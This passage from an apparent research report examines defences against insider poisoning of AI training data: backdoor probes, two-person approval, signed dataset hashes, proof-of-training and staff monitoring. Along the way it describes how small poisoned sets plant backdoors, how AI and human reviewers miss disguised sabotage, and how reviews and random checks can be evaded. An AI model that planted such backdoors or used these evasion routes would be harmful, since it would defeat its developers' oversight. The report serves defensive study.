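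These probes can detect a backdoor only while the trigger is present, so they are better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking it before release. Reese and colleagues also got good results from probes on backdoored language models, but they built them using inputs that contained the trigger, which an auditor would not know. Lamerton and Roger note that nobody has settled whether the 2024 result would hold for models trained to evade such probes.

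Marks and colleagues ran a more realistic test in 2025, which Lamerton and Roger summarise. One group trained models with hidden objectives, and other groups tried to discover those objectives without being told what they were. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into more understandable pieces, could recover hidden objectives. Asking the models directly never worked under realistic conditions. This test is the best evidence here that an auditor can find something without knowing what to look for, although it was run under controlled conditions. It also does not rely on a fixed trigger phrase. Lamerton and Roger did not try white-box methods on their own loyal models, but they encourage others to do so.

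### From an alarm to a culprit

A detector can correctly flag a flaw in a model even when nobody tampered with the training data. Reese and colleagues found that models trained on clean data can develop "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass. Outsiders can sometimes exploit these flaws as they would a planted backdoor. Detectors often confuse the two, so a company that treated every alarm as sabotage would end up investigating innocent employees.

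To find out whether somebody planted the behaviour, investigators would have to trace it to the training examples that produced it. Banerjee and Aarne list this as an open problem, though they think it should be easier than filtering for every possible kind of poison because the investigators already know what behaviour they are looking for. The company also needs to find those examples to repair the model. Reese and colleagues warn that nobody can yet be sure of removing a backdoor completely from a trained model, so the safest remedy is to train again without the poisoned examples. If the company can't identify them, it may train the same backdoor into the replacement.

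## Evidence for least privilege, separation of duties and two-person approval

Because poisoned data is hard to find once it is in a dataset, developers have good reason to limit who can add data. Experts widely recommend doing this through least privilege, separation of duties and two-person approval, but nobody appears to have published a test of these controls on a real training dataset. The closest evidence, from workplace fraud and software review, suggests that approvers often miss changes that someone has deliberately disguised.

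### How the controls would work on a dataset

If a company keeps its filtered web text in a shared folder with no controls, anyone who works on the data can change any file.

Under least privilege, people have only the access their work requires. A researcher who trains models, for example, can read the filtered training text but not change it. Software normally writes the finished files, so hardly anybody needs to edit them by hand, and a company can remove write access from most people without interfering with their work.

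Separation of duties and two-person approval are easy to confuse. If one engineer writes a new spam filter and another runs it without reading it, the company has separated the duties, but nobody has checked the filter. If the second engineer must read and approve the filter before running it, the company also has two-person approval.

| Step | Who does it | What they should be unable to do |
|---|---|---|
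| Propose a change | Any data engineer, working on a copy | Save to the official dataset |
| Approve the change | Someone from another team who understands the data | Approve their own proposals |
| Run the job | An automated account | Run code that nobody has approved |
| Manage the storage | A few administrators | Approve changes to the data, or alter permissions alone |
| Make an emergency repair | The engineer on duty, through a temporary account | Keep the access afterwards, or erase the record of using it |

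Approval has to apply to one exact version of a change. Otherwise an engineer could show the approver a harmless filter and then run a different one. The storage system should also block unapproved saves, so that nobody can skip the review, as somebody at xAI did when changing Grok's instructions.

Emergencies need their own procedure. If a damaged file stops a training run at three in the morning, the engineer on duty may not be able to wait for an approver. The company can provide a temporary account that expires after an hour or two and log everything the engineer does with it. A colleague checks the repair the next day, and if something is wrong, the company restores a version of the model saved before the emergency. Without such a procedure, engineers would probably keep permanent administrator rights for emergencies.

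### Forty engineers and three remaining accounts

At a hypothetical company, forty engineers, two storage administrators and the automated account that runs the filters can each overwrite the filtered dataset. The company removes the engineers' write access and requires a second engineer to approve any change an engineer proposes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who can overwrite the dataset alone | 40 | 0 |
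| Storage administrators who can do so | 2 | 2 |
| Automated accounts that can do so | 1 | 1 |
| Engineers who can read and copy the dataset | 40 | 40 |

The reform has cut the number of accounts that can change the dataset without another person's approval from 43 to three. It has not reduced the risk of theft, because all forty engineers can still copy the files. Any two engineers could also cooperate to make a harmful change, with one proposing it and the other approving it, and there are 780 such pairs. Choosing approvers from a small separate group would reduce that number.

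The automated account runs whatever code it is given. If any engineer can edit that code without approval, all forty can still change the dataset, so the reform has achieved almost nothing. The company therefore has to protect the filtering code, its settings and the account's password as carefully as the data.

The administrators are harder to guard against because either could overwrite a file, restore an engineer's old permissions or switch off the approval rule. The company could require both to approve such actions, or use storage that prevents anyone from overwriting a finished version for a fixed period.

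A rough calculation shows how much the reform's benefit depends on the approvers. Suppose one person in a thousand would sabotage the dataset if they could, and only the administrators can control the automated account. Before the reform, the chance that at least one of the 42 people is a saboteur is about 4.1%. If approvers stop every harmful change proposed by a lone engineer, the chance that somebody can get a harmful change through falls to about 0.3%, most of which comes from the two administrators. If approvers miss half of these changes, it falls only to about 2.2%.

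A foreign intelligence service would choose its targets deliberately and would probably try to recruit an administrator. But the company can screen and supervise two administrators much more thoroughly than forty engineers.

### Losses from workplace fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) has collected far more cases of insider misconduct than anyone has from AI companies. For the ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), 2,402 fraud examiners each described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The ACFE then compared losses at organisations with and without each of 18 controls.

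Least privilege, separation of duties and two-person approval are not among the 18. The closest are management review, in which managers check what their staff have done, and job rotation or compulsory holidays, which give a second person a chance to see a colleague's work.

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 55% |
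| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 50% |
| Job rotation or compulsory holidays | $65,000 | $128,000 | 49% |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | $100,000 | $108,000 | 7% |

These differences are correlations, and the code of conduct is the best reason to treat them cautiously. A written code is unlikely to halve the amount people steal. Organisations that have one are probably better run in other ways too, and the same may be true of organisations that rotate jobs. Size alone probably does not explain the differences, because the median loss was between $100,000 and $126,000 in all four size groups, even though larger organisations are much more likely to have these controls.

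The survey also includes only discovered frauds. A fraud that separation of duties prevented would not appear in it, so the figures could understate the benefit of prevention. They could also overstate the benefit of any one control, since organisations often have several at once.

Almost half of the fraud cases involved more than one perpetrator. The median loss was $55,000 for one person, $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more. ACFE suggests that losses rise with more perpetrators partly because people working together can get around controls more easily, although a large fraud may also need more people. Two-person approval cannot rule out collusion, but it forces a saboteur to tell somebody else about the plan, and that person might report it. Partners in a fraud can split the money, whereas a disgruntled engineer who wants to ruin a model has less to offer an accomplice, unless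 a foreign state is paying.

Controls also fail when people override them. Examiners blamed a third of the frauds on a lack of controls and another 19% on someone overriding existing controls.

### Whether reviewers notice sabotage

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota secretly tested the people who review changes to Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. Using false identities, they proposed small corrections, called patches, that would each introduce a security flaw. The flaws depended on weaknesses already in the surrounding code, so the new lines looked harmless by themselves. *A Full Disclosure of the Case Study of the "Hypocrite Commits" Paper* (2021) includes the patches and the replies to them.

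The reviewers stopped all three flawed patches but recognised the planted flaw in only one. They knew about that flaw because the Linux project had accepted a nearly identical patch from somebody else and had to reverse it in 2019. In the other two, they objected to unrelated mistakes and missed the sabotage. The researchers did not send corrected versions, but a real attacker probably would have. The researchers had also meant a fourth patch to be harmful, then realised it was correct, and the project adopted it.

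A later review of the university's submissions found that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of Linux, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. Three patches are too few for a useful success rate. The experiment angered the people it tested, who had not agreed to take part, and the researchers withdrew their paper.

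Before revealing the experiment, one of the researchers asked Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, about the danger of reviewers missing security flaws. He replied, "We are human, no development process can prevent this." He added that senior developers do not recheck everything they receive from colleagues they trust, because they assume those colleagues have already reviewed it.

The backdoor in XZ Utils, discovered in 2024, shows how an attacker can exploit a project's trust. XZ Utils is a file-compression tool that thousands of other projects use. The attacker contributed useful work for more than two years and became one of its maintainers, who approve changes and publish new versions. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes how the backdoor had several stages and became active only when OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, used the tool.

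By then the attacker had become a reviewer, so they no longer had to deceive one. A two-person rule might have helped, but a small volunteer project may not have a second person with the time to read everything. The attacker also hid part of the backdoor in unreadable compressed files that were supposedly there for testing. A Microsoft engineer discovered the backdoor only after noticing that logins had become about half a second slower.

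In *CyberDual* (2026), AI agents hid attacks in ordinary maintenance work on real software, and other AI agents reviewed the changes. A separate program then tested whether each attack still worked after the review. Claude Code caught 85% of the attacks with one model and 88% with another, while OpenAI's Codex caught 91%. The reviewers tended to miss attacks when they did not read the planted lines or run the altered code, and the projects' own tests did not help.

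An insider may be able to practise on the company's AI reviewer before submitting anything. If each disguised version had an independent 9% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten versions in private would have about a 61% chance of finding one that worked.

Reviewers also do worse when they have more to read. *PRWeaver* (2026) tested three AI reviewers, all using a small model, on an attack spread over several changes to a piece of software. As the number of harmless changes around the attack grew, Claude Code's detection rate fell from 71% to 60% when it reviewed changes one at a time, and from 67% to 22% when it reviewed the whole batch together. The other two reviewers' rates fell to a similar level on whole batches. A company should therefore avoid approving a month's worth of changes in one sitting.

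The closest test on AI development itself, reported in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), used research projects. One researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly and produced 12 sabotaged versions. Twenty-five auditors tried to identify the sabotaged ones. They had 90 minutes per project, a full record of the work, help from AI and unlimited computing power, and they knew that each project had an even chance of being sabotaged.

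The auditors rated a sabotaged project as more suspicious than an honest one 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the first 30 minutes, the rate was 51%. They fully identified only 17% of the sabotage they had a chance to find. Claude Fable 5.1 identified 32% without running any experiments, so the best AI models may already be better at this than people.

When Shenoy and colleagues combined the best findings from two auditors, the average score for identifying sabotage rose from 22% to 34%, with half marks for a partial answer. This assumes that somebody could tell the correct findings from the mistaken ones. A whole research project offers more places to hide sabotage than a single change to a dataset, but a busy colleague with no reason to suspect anything is unlikely to spend 90 minutes on an approval.

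### Reviewing data instead of code

Data is probably harder to review than code, mainly because there is so much of it. A person who spent 20 seconds on each of 100,000 training examples would need about 14 working weeks. An AI model could read them much faster, but the results from *PRWeaver* suggest that it should not read them all in one batch.

A line of code also has a purpose, so a reviewer can ask why it is there and run the program to see what it does, whereas a training example may serve only to enlarge the dataset. To see the combined effect of the bribed engineer's flour recipes, the approver would have to train a model on them and then think to ask it about flour.

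A company can avoid much of this work by requiring engineers to change the code that produces the filtered dataset instead of editing the dataset itself. The approver then reads a new spam rule of perhaps ten lines, and the automated account applies the rule to billions of documents. Anyone who doubts the result can run the same code on the same raw files and check that the output matches.

For small repairs, the approver can compare the dataset before and after the change. If an engineer asks to replace 12 damaged files and the comparison shows 262 altered ones, the approver can refuse without understanding machine learning. This check would catch someone secretly adding the 250 documents that were enough for a simple backdoor in earlier experiments.

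This method works less well for new material. Nobody can reproduce an annotator's answers by running a program, and a company that buys 50,000 demonstrations from a contractor has no earlier version to compare them with. Examples written by an AI model are an intermediate case, because an approver can read the instructions that produced them, but running those instructions again will usually give different examples.

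| Control | Tested on AI development | Tested in other fields | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | No published test on a training pipeline | ACFE did not measure it | Mostly expert recommendation, although removing access plainly reduces the number of people who can use it |
| Separation of duties | No published test on a training pipeline | ACFE found lower losses with similar controls, which may have other causes | Weak and indirect |
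| Two-person approval | Not on datasets; auditors of AI research did little better than guessing (Shenoy and colleagues) | AI reviewers caught 85% to 91% of attacks on software (*CyberDual*); Linux reviewers recognised one planted flaw in three | Moderate for code, very limited for data |

### What AI companies disclose

AI companies publish some information about these controls, but little that would let an outsider judge how well they protect training data. The Frontier Model Forum brief that recommends all three controls draws on its members' publications and on conversations with their security experts, so it is a good guide to what companies consider sensible. It does not list which companies use the controls.

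*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) summarises two reports from that year in which Anthropic describes its own controls in more detail. The reports list limits on how fast data can leave the network, access that requires several people for the most sensitive assets, and a rule that computers run only approved programs. They also mention physical security keys, separated networks and central monitoring for unusual activity.

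Slowing down outgoing data helps against theft but not against someone who edits a file in place. Requiring several people to approve access would help against tampering if Anthropic counts its training datasets among its most sensitive assets, which is unclear from the summary. According to the summary, Anthropic says these protections are meant for unsophisticated insiders and non-state attackers.

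*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* is a guide to what developers should tell regulators about the risks of models they use internally. It recommends a report at least every three months. For insider threats, the report would cover:

- the rules that decide who gets access to internal models
- roughly how many employees and contractors can use a model, fine-tune it or reach its weights
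- how many can use versions with weaker safety restrictions
- which sensitive operations need approval from several people
- the results of simulated attacks by insiders, including some with help from a foreign intelligence service
- any security breaches and how the company responded

Developers would send this material to regulators in a confidential annex, because a public description of the controls could help a malicious insider. Much of it goes beyond what the law requires. The guide calls California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act minimal, and developers have a lot of discretion over what they report. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must describe all the security measures they have put in place.

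Even a developer that followed the guide completely might reveal little about its datasets. The guide mentions poisoned training data as a form of sabotage, but the numbers it requests concern access to models. It also excludes harm that insiders could do without using an internal model, which would include overwriting a file.

Companies could fill much of this gap by also reporting how many people and automated accounts can change the final training data without anyone else's approval. In the example of the forty engineers, the company would report 43 before its reform and 3 afterwards. An auditor could check the figure against the storage system's permissions, but would also need to check who can edit the code that the automated account runs.

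### The cost to research

Researchers may object that these controls would slow them down. AI development involves constant experimentation, and people who have to ask permission for every small change will run fewer experiments.

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) provides some evidence on how long careful review takes. It examined how people reviewed changes that AI agents had written for projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. For changes written by Claude Code, the median delay was 5.1 hours when the change affected security and 1.7 hours when it did not. For another agent, Devin, the difference was about 16 hours. People also discussed the security changes more and accepted 61.5% of them, compared with 77.3% of other changes. The study did not compare projects with and without review, so it cannot show how much time an approval rule adds, but it does suggest that a typical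 delay is hours rather than weeks.

If a company made 30 changes to its final data mixture and each waited five hours for approval, the delays would total about six days, or less if some overlapped. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days to train, not counting post-training. A six-day delay would be noticeable but probably bearable for a model that millions of people will use.

Requiring approval for every experiment would be much worse than requiring it only when a change is about to enter the official dataset. The Olmo 3 team trained many very small models to choose a mixture, and checking the data for each one would have achieved little. Researchers can work freely on their own copies, which would leave approvers with fewer requests and more time to read each one.

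Delays are most expensive once training has started. If each processor costs $2 per hour, leaving 1,024 processors idle for five hours would cost about $10,000. That cost alone could justify allowing emergency access, but the company should investigate if the same engineer uses it repeatedly.

Sabotage also takes time to clean up. When the University of Minnesota's experiment became widely known in 2021, Kroah-Hartman asked Linux developers to stop accepting the university's patches and to check all its earlier ones. According to a reader's comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), the official report on the episode thanked 85 developers for doing this. The developers knew which patches to check because Linux keeps a public record of every change and who submitted it.

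## Signed records of training data and what they can prove

Two-person approval protects a dataset only if the approved version reaches the model. Signed records let a company check this by showing whether a file has changed since somebody approved it. They also make it easier to clean up after an incident. They cannot show that the file was free of poison when it was approved.

### Three recipe files

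A cryptographic hash is a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short code. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 64-character code. The same file always gives the same code, changing one letter gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code.

Suppose a company trains its cooking assistant on three files, containing bread, soup and cake recipes. Once an approver has accepted them, the company's software hashes each file, then hashes the list of the three resulting codes to get one value. It signs that value with a private key, a secret number that only the signing system holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signing system signed exactly this value. Just before training, the software hashes the files again and compares the result with the signed value.

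The codes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| | No tampering | Soup file altered after approval | Bread file poisoned before approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread file before training | 7c1e | 7c1e | 9f20 |
| Soup file before training | a942 | 03fb | a942 |
| Cake file before training | e58d | e58d | e58d |
| Combined value before training | 61b0 | c7d4 | 2b6c |
| Value signed at approval | 61b0 | 61b0 | 2b6c |
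| Result | Training starts | Training stops | Training starts |

If somebody changes "teaspoon" to "tablespoon" in one soup recipe after approval, the values no longer match and training stops. But if the engineer bribed by the flour company adds recipes to the bread file a week before approval and the approver misses them, the software signs the poisoned version. Every later check then succeeds, because the signature proves only that the file hasn't changed since it was signed.

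*Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for recording where media came from, describes a signed hash as a way to verify that a poisoning attack has not modified a dataset. A signed hash can do this only for attacks that happen after the hash is recorded.

### Keys, costs and standards

An insider who can both edit the files and use the private key can sign the altered version. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that produces signed lists of the data and other components behind a model. Engineers submit training jobs to a platform that holds the only signing key. This keeps the key away from the engineers but makes the platform's administrators more attractive targets.

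A list of hashes becomes unwieldy for billions of documents. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing each document, combining the hashes in pairs, hashing each pair, and repeating until one hash remains. Someone can then prove that a document belongs to a dataset of ten billion by supplying about 34 hashes. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes including each example's label in the tree, so that changing one label after signing would stop training. It also suggests publishing the final hash in a log that nobody can rewrite.

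A nightly check of the data would miss a storage administrator who swapped a file an hour before training. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a system that checks the data as it enters the memory of the processor that will train on it. On about 40,000 short texts, the system's checks took up 5% of the time needed to load and prepare the data, compared with 76% for conventional software. Storing a code for every example made the text dataset 5% larger. At 64 bytes per code, ten billion documents would need 640 gigabytes, which is small compared with the size of the documents.

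Companies already sign finished models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation that, much like the recipe example, puts one signature on a list of file hashes. The list can include datasets as well as weights. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), NVIDIA and Google's Kaggle have built the standard into their libraries of downloadable models. In June 2025, recording the sources of a model's training data was still a plan.

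### Storage and logs

A hash can reveal that a file has changed, but the company needs the original to restore it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage, which lets people add a new version of a dataset but not overwrite an old one. They also recommend keeping copies in distant locations and hashing them regularly to check for changes.

Data legitimately changes many times between the web crawl and the final mixture, so the company also needs a log of every transformation. An entry might record that on 3 March a particular account ran version 12 of the spam filter on one file and produced another, with the hashes of both files and the name of the approver. If each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it, nobody can delete or edit an old entry without breaking the chain of hashes.

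The log should cover more than data. Gan and Ghodsi cite the alleged sabotage at ByteDance as an example of the danger, but signed datasets would not have stopped it, because the company accuses its intern of changing code. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signing a record of the dataset, training code, settings and software versions, and linking it to the hash of the finished model.

For synthetic data, Banerjee and Aarne want the log to identify the model that wrote each example. A model can pass on a hidden trait through text that seems unrelated to the trait, but only to a model built on the same base model. Without this record, a company cannot tell which examples carry this risk.

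### Cleaning up after an incident

Suppose the company discovers the flour bribe in July. The log shows that the engineer's account first changed the bread file on 3 March. Investigators can follow the hash of that version through each later step to the models trained on it. The February model is unaffected, but the April model used the file. The June model is also suspect, even if it never used the file, because the April model wrote some of its training demonstrations.

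The company can restore the 2 March version of the dataset and reapply the changes other people made afterwards. Without a log, it might have to distrust everything added since it hired the engineer.

A record of the order in which training data was used could also reduce retraining. If a 47-day run reached the poisoned file on day 30, the company could resume from a copy of the model saved on day 29 and repeat 18 days of training. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally keep the weights, data and settings from every training step, but they expect this to require too much storage. Daily copies of the model would be enough for this repair.

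Such a log identifies the account that made a change, but someone other than its owner may have used the account. It lists everything the account changed without showing which changes were malicious. It would also miss an engineer who only read the filtering code and told an outsider how to get past it, unless the company logged reading as well as editing.

Google (2025), which helped develop model signing, hopes that machine-readable records will eventually automate much of this work.

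### Testing the filters with planted samples

Signing a filter's code shows whether someone has replaced the approved version, but an insider who helps write the filter can weaken it before approval. Planting known bad samples, which Banerjee and Aarne call "canary testing", can reveal the weakness.

For example, a filter that normally catches 95% of planted samples would miss about ten out of 200. If it missed 30, that would be very unlikely to be chance, and the company should find out what had changed. The company must also remove the planted samples that the filter missed so that they don't poison its own model.

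The people who maintain the filter should not know which samples are planted. Otherwise, an insider could make the filter catch those samples and let similar ones through. Even a secret test may miss a narrow weakness. If an insider changed the filter to accept any document containing the name of one flour company, 200 planted samples that did not name the company would not reveal the change. Regularly replacing the samples would help, but Banerjee and Aarne give no test results for the method.

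### Proving which data trained a model

Signatures on a dataset and a model do not prove that the model was trained on that dataset. The engineer who runs the training job could load an extra file and leave it out of the record. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes provenance, which can show which datasets were eligible for training, from a proof of training, which can show which batches the trainer used.

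*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the idea of a "proof of training data". The trainer gives a verifier the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. The verifier could repeat the entire run, but that would take as much computation as the original, so Choi and colleagues look for evidence that takes less computation to check.

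Choi and colleagues first deal with forged records. A dishonest trainer may be able to construct a second plausible training history for the same model. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that the model would then appear to have been both trained and not trained on the same examples. Choi and colleagues therefore calculate the model's random starting weights and the order of its data from the hashes of the data. Changing one example would change the whole order, which makes it very hard to invent a different dataset afterwards that fits the saved models.

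The next test relies on temporary memorisation. Just after a model trains on a passage, it predicts that passage unusually well compared with text it hasn't trained on. The verifier can sample 1% of the data and check that each saved model shows this effect most strongly on the passages it had supposedly just trained on. If a result looks wrong, the verifier repeats that part of the training.

The memorisation test, run on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, could distinguish stretches of training that used all the declared data from ones that left out as little as 5% of it. It could not detect secret additions, because the verifier had no copy of the added text to test. Large additions still caused a suspicious jump in the weights, and the verifier could confirm the discrepancy by repeating that part of the training. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition in a few places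 would escape detection and that their method cannot spot inserted backdoors. The method is therefore a weak defence against an insider who needs only 250 documents to insert one.

### Replaying parts of the run

Later systems record more of the run and repeat randomly chosen steps. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) add a signed entry for every training step, with short fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after. Their system repeats about 1% of the steps and checks that the results match. It detected undeclared, missing and substituted data almost every time, in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. This is much stronger evidence than the 2023 tests offered, but Liu and Sharma spread their simulated attacks evenly through the run. They also assume that the trainer cannot tamper with the program that signs the entries, though someone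 who controls the machines might try.

An attack confined to a few steps is harder to catch by random checking. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) calculate that ten random checks in a 200-step run have a 41% chance of finding at least one false step if there are ten, but a 5% chance if there is only one. They also tried making steps with unusual measurements more likely to be checked. For two patterns of tampering with the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, this cut auditing time by 49% and 67%. For skipped steps, which left little trace in the measurements, it increased auditing time by 38%.

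An exact comparison requires the repeated step to give exactly the same numbers. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *OPEN-1B* (2026) removed this variation from an entire pre-training run and released the data, the code and a hash for every step. Anyone can repeat any step on an ordinary computer. Because of the extra work, the model was trained on about a tenth as much text as a comparable model, and it scored worse on benchmarks.

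A verifier who repeats training steps has to see the data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs, but it is very slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews a system that takes two to four minutes to prove one fine-tuning step, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps on one processor would take two to four weeks. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation by proving only how well a finished model performs on text that an auditor chooses. The main calculations take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, but the proof does not show which data the model was trained on.

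A company checking its own engineers has access to the training data, so it can rerun training steps and has little need for zero-knowledge proofs. These proofs would be more useful when the company wants to convince a regulator or customer without revealing the data.

Neither approach would expose the bribed engineer's bread recipes, because the model did train on the approved file. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude poison that was in the data before the record began. An earlier scheme has the same limit. It "only guarantees that the data provided were actually used" (*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, 2020).

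| Method | Largest model in the main tests | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation tests on saved models (Choi and colleagues) | 124 million parameters | 1.3% of the training computation, plus any repeated training |
| Signed entry for every step, with 1% repeated (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Sealed fine-tuning record, with random steps repeated (*ReplayAudit*) | 7 billion | 13% to 50% more training time, mostly to make steps exactly repeatable, plus the audit |
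| Public record in which anyone can repeat any step (*OPEN-1B*) | About 1 billion | Core calculations several times slower |
| Zero-knowledge proof of each fine-tuning step (reviewed in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*) | 13 billion | About 1,000 times as long as the step |

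## Evidence for monitoring staff

A signed log might show that an engineer's account changed the bread file on 3 March, but somebody still has to suspect that the change was malicious. Companies monitor staff partly so that someone becomes suspicious sooner. They can log what people do to data, run software that flags unusual behaviour, or rely on colleagues and managers to notice warning signs. Some evidence supports using these practices against theft and crude sabotage, but nobody appears to have published a test of any of them against data poisoning.

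### What each practice could notice

Monitoring can detect bulk copying of training data more easily than small malicious additions. Olmo 3's final mixture of 5.9 trillion tokens would take up roughly 24 terabytes as plain text, so copying all of it would leave a large trace in the network logs. The 250 documents that planted a simple backdoor in earlier experiments take up less than two megabytes, and if an engineer adds them through the normal approval process, the log entry looks like any other.

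The table gives the likely results for a company that uses all three practices.

| Action | Logs | Software that flags unusual behaviour | Colleagues and managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a whole dataset | Record the transfer | Probably flags the volume | Unlikely to notice |
| Photographing a page of filtering rules | Record only that someone opened the page | Unlikely to flag a page the person often reads | Might see it happen |
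| Overwriting a file at three in the morning | Record the account and the time | Probably flags it, unless the person often works at night | Might ask why |
| Adding 250 poisoned documents in an approved change | Record the change but not its purpose | Unlikely to flag it | Might know about a grievance or a plan |
| Deliberately choosing the worse of two answers | Record each choice | Might flag an annotator who often disagrees with others | Might blame carelessness |

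Software can also monitor the people who grant approvals. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, lists approvals granted within seconds as one sign that an insider is abusing their access. A similar rule for training data could flag someone who approved 100,000 examples without opening the file.

### Forty-nine cases of sabotage

The US Secret Service and the CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute studied insiders who had sabotaged their employers' computers. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005) covers 49 incidents at American organisations between 1996 and 2002, most of them in information and telecommunications. The researchers read investigators' reports and court records and interviewed police, prosecutors and some of the companies. They left out insiders who mainly wanted money or information, so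 the study provides little evidence about bribed employees or spies.

Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of the cases. Most of the saboteurs (85%) had a grievance, nearly always about work. A particular event or series of events usually prompted the attack, most commonly the loss of the saboteur's job.

A laid-off software developer used a former colleague's password to deface the company's website. An investigation failed to identify the culprit. Six weeks later the developer got in again, reset every password on the network and replaced 4,000 prices with false ones. The case is one of the closer parallels to data poisoning, but false prices are much easier to notice than a backdoor.

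Before the attacks, 80% of the saboteurs had worried somebody with their behaviour, for example by arriving late, arguing with colleagues or doing poor work. In 31% of cases, somebody else knew something about the insider's plans or activities. That person was often a colleague, so in about one case in five somebody at work could have reported the insider.

The study has no comparison group of employees who behaved badly at work but didn't commit sabotage. Suppose a company has five saboteurs among its 5,000 employees. If four of the saboteurs and a tenth of everyone else are often late or argumentative, managers would have to find those four among about 500 people. A direct threat is a more useful warning, but only 20% of the saboteurs in the study made one.

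The victims usually discovered the sabotage because something had visibly gone wrong. They noticed an irregularity in 63% of the cases and a system failure in 42%, with some overlap. People outside the security team, including some customers, noticed the problem in 71% of the cases.

Logs then helped to identify the insider in 70% of the cases, even though three-quarters of the saboteurs had tried to hide their identity or actions. In a third of the cases the insider had used somebody else's username and password, so investigators could not assume that the owner of the account was responsible. A poisoned dataset may never cause a visible failure, in which case nobody would have a reason to search the logs.

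All 49 cases came from news reports, court databases or Secret Service investigations. Keeney and colleagues acknowledge that the cases may not be typical, because organisations often keep such incidents quiet. The study also could not include insiders who were never caught. Somebody who argues with their manager and then wrecks a server is an obvious suspect, so the study may exaggerate how often saboteurs show warning signs. ByteDance's account of its unhappy intern would fit the pattern, though the intern denies the sabotage. A patient spy might behave well at work and show no warning signs.

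### High scores on simulated employees

Software that flags unusual behaviour learns what each employee normally does and looks for departures from it, such as logging in at night or copying far more files than usual. Companies rarely share records of their staff's behaviour, so researchers often test this software on the CERT datasets, which contain the emails, logins, web browsing and file use of simulated employees.

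Detectors do very well on this data. *Chimera* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested four and reported F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.96. F1 combines sensitivity with precision (the share of alerts that are correct) and has a maximum of 1. The same four methods scored between 0.69 and 0.82 on a newer set of simulated data, in which AI models played the staff of 20-person organisations.

The detectors did much worse when Yu and colleagues trained them on CERT data and tested them on the newer data. Three of the four flagged everything as malicious. The fourth caught 70% to 75% of the malicious cases, but about two-thirds of its alerts were wrong. A detector that scores well on CERT data could therefore be useless for monitoring a company's own staff.

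Five security experts also rated samples of the data for realism. On average, they gave CERT's data 1.78 out of 5 and the newer data 4.20, almost the same score as they gave records from a competition between real people. The newer data is still simulated, though, and its makers have an interest in showing that it is better.

Glasser and Lindauer, who built the CERT data, explain in *Bridging the Gap* that they based some of the simulated behaviour on research and some on their own plausible but untested theories. In one of their scenarios, an employee loses colleagues to layoffs, becomes unhappy, starts arriving late and uploads company documents to Dropbox. A detector that learns from this data to connect lateness with theft has only learned the designers' assumption. Glasser and Lindauer say such data can confirm that software finds a defined pattern, such as very frequent use of USB drives.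 It cannot confirm that people who behave this way are more likely to be malicious.

The CERT data also omits much of what happens at an AI company. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) points out that the data has no chat threads or descriptions of proposed code changes, and no examples of an insider gradually gathering data before stealing it. A detector trained on the CERT data cannot learn what a suspicious edit to a training dataset looks like.

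### Why most alerts would be wrong

Malicious employees are also far too common in the CERT data to be realistic. The version described in *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) has 70 malicious employees out of 1,000, and a real company with that many would probably fail.

If five of a company's 5,000 employees were malicious, monitoring software with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag an average of 4.5 malicious people and 50 innocent ones. Only about 8% of its alerts would be right.

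| Company and detector | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 staff, 70 malicious; 90% sensitivity, 1% false positives | 63 | 9 | 87% |
| 5,000 staff, 5 malicious; 90% sensitivity, 1% false positives | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| 5,000 staff, 5 malicious; 99% sensitivity, 1% false positives | 5 | 50 | 9% |
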